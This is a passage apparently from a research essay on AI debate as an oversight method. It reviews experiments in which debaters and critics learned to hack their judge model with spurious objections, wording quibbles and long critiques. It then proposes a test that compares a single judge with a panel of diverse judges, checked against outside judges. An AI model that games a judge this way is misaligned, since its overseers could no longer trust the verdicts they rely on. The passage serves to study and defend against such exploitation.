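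Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues had more mixed results. The solver became more accurate on easier mathematics problems, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and hacking of the judge got worse. A debater may therefore learn to give true answers even while the judge increasingly believes false criticism of those answers.

Neither experiment used a panel of different judges. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts on each debate and used the average as the reward, so if six of the eight favored Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. But all eight verdicts came from one model and reflected its preference for long critiques.

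### What a direct test would need

A direct test would be to train debaters from the same starting model under different judging arrangements. One group could face a single judge that gives eight verdicts, and another a panel of eight different models that give one each. Both groups would get the same amount of judging, so any difference between them would come from the variety of judges. Researchers should choose eight models that rarely err on the same debates, not just models from different developers.

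If a debater's reward is the average of the judges' verdicts, it gains from every judge it fools. Bob sometimes earned a partial reward by quibbling over the wording of a problem, although this rarely won him a majority of the eight verdicts. Under a majority rule, he would have earned nothing for most of those quibbles, but he would also have learned less about how close an honest argument came to succeeding.

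The questions should have answers that the researchers can check but the judges can't work out, as with the hidden stories in earlier experiments. Each arrangement would need several training runs, because a single run could easily mislead. When Zhou trained a Gemma model against its own verdicts, the model learned to exploit the judge in three of five runs. The researchers should also hold speaking order and length limits constant, or vary them on purpose.

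The most important measurements would come from outside judges that the debaters never trained against, including people and models from other families. At intervals during training, the researchers would record these judges' votes on the same debates the panel reads. If the false arguments that persuade the panel also persuade most of the outside judges, the debaters have found an error the judges share, and adding more judges of the same kinds won't help. If most of the outside judges reject those arguments, the debaters have learned the habits of one panel, and changing its members during training might be enough to stop them.
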